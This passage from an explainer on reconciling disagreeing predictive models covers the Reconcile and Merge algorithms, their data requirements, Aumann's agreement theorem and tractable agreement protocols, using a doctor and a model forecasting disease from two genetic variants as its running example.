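Both predictors start out calibrated, with a squared error of 0.21, so neither accuracy nor overall calibration is a reason to prefer one. They disagree on half of all patients. Reconcile makes four corrections, two to each predictor, and lowers both errors to 0.19. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that Reconcile stops within about 13,400 rounds.

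Machine learning researchers worry about predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give the same person very different predictions. Roth and colleagues reply that at least one of any two such models can be improved. The problem persists in practice because developers restrict themselves to one kind of model. Each of the two predictors in the table began as a rule based on one variant, but the corrected versions use both.

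The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the predictors are or how many features they use. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it grows as 1/(α³ε²), compared with 1/(αε²) for estimating the average outcome in a single group that makes up a share α of the population. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 800,000 and 2,000 examples.

### What agreement leaves open

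After Reconcile runs, both predictors in the table give 0.7 to patients with both variants, whose average outcome is 0.9. Reconcile uses data only from people on whom the predictors differ, so it can't detect an error they share. Merge, an earlier algorithm that Roth and colleagues discuss as an alternative, calibrates on every combination of the two predictions. It would correct this error because the patients who receive 0.7 from both predictors are exactly those with both variants.

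Neither procedure can determine a "true" probability for one patient, because patients whose outcomes average 0.9 may still differ in ways that neither predictor uses. Roth and colleagues emphasize that they guarantee agreement, not truth. They still see philosophical value in agreement, because it gives the forecasts a kind of objectivity that doesn't depend on what either side thinks probability is.

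The guarantee also allows exceptions. Suppose two models agree to within one percentage point on 99 percent of people, and Kasey is in the remaining 1 percent. Roth and colleagues can't say which prediction is right for Kasey. But because such cases are rare, an institution can practically send them to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is better for the person.

### Forecasters who know different things

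Reconcile assumes that both sides accept the same data. In practice, a doctor may have examined the patient, while a model has only the records. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal Bayesian reasoners start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have different observations and don't share them.

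Roth and colleagues point out that this differs from their own setting. Two Bayesians with the same prior and data would agree automatically, but forecasters without a prior can disagree even when they share all their data.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends Aumann's idea to forecasters who aren't ideal Bayesians. It replaces the common prior with calibration conditions that practical algorithms can meet, and aims for approximate agreement within a limited number of steps. The two parties take turns announcing forecasts, and each one's forecasts must be calibrated given what the other has just said. In one version, a person can reply by naming the action they would take instead of giving a probability.

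The conversation must soon lead to agreement, for a reason that also appears in the accuracy theorem. If the doctor's forecasts are calibrated among patients to whom the model has just given the same forecast, her squared error is lower than the model's by the average squared difference between their forecasts. If their forecasts differ by at least ε on a share δ of patients, her reply lowers the error by at least δε². The model's next forecasts improve on hers in the same way, so the doctor and the model reach approximate agreement within about 1/(δε²) steps.

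Suppose the model in the two-variant example uses only G and the doctor knows only about H. For a patient with both variants, the model predicts 0.7. The doctor infers that the patient has G and replies with 0.9, and the model's prediction changes to 0.9. One exchange gives the correct average for all four kinds of patient, which Reconcile didn't do.

But the parties can also agree too early. If the disease develops in all patients who have exactly one of the two variants, and in no others, the model and the doctor both start at 0.5. Neither forecast gives the other party any new information, so they agree immediately, although their combined information is enough to predict every outcome.
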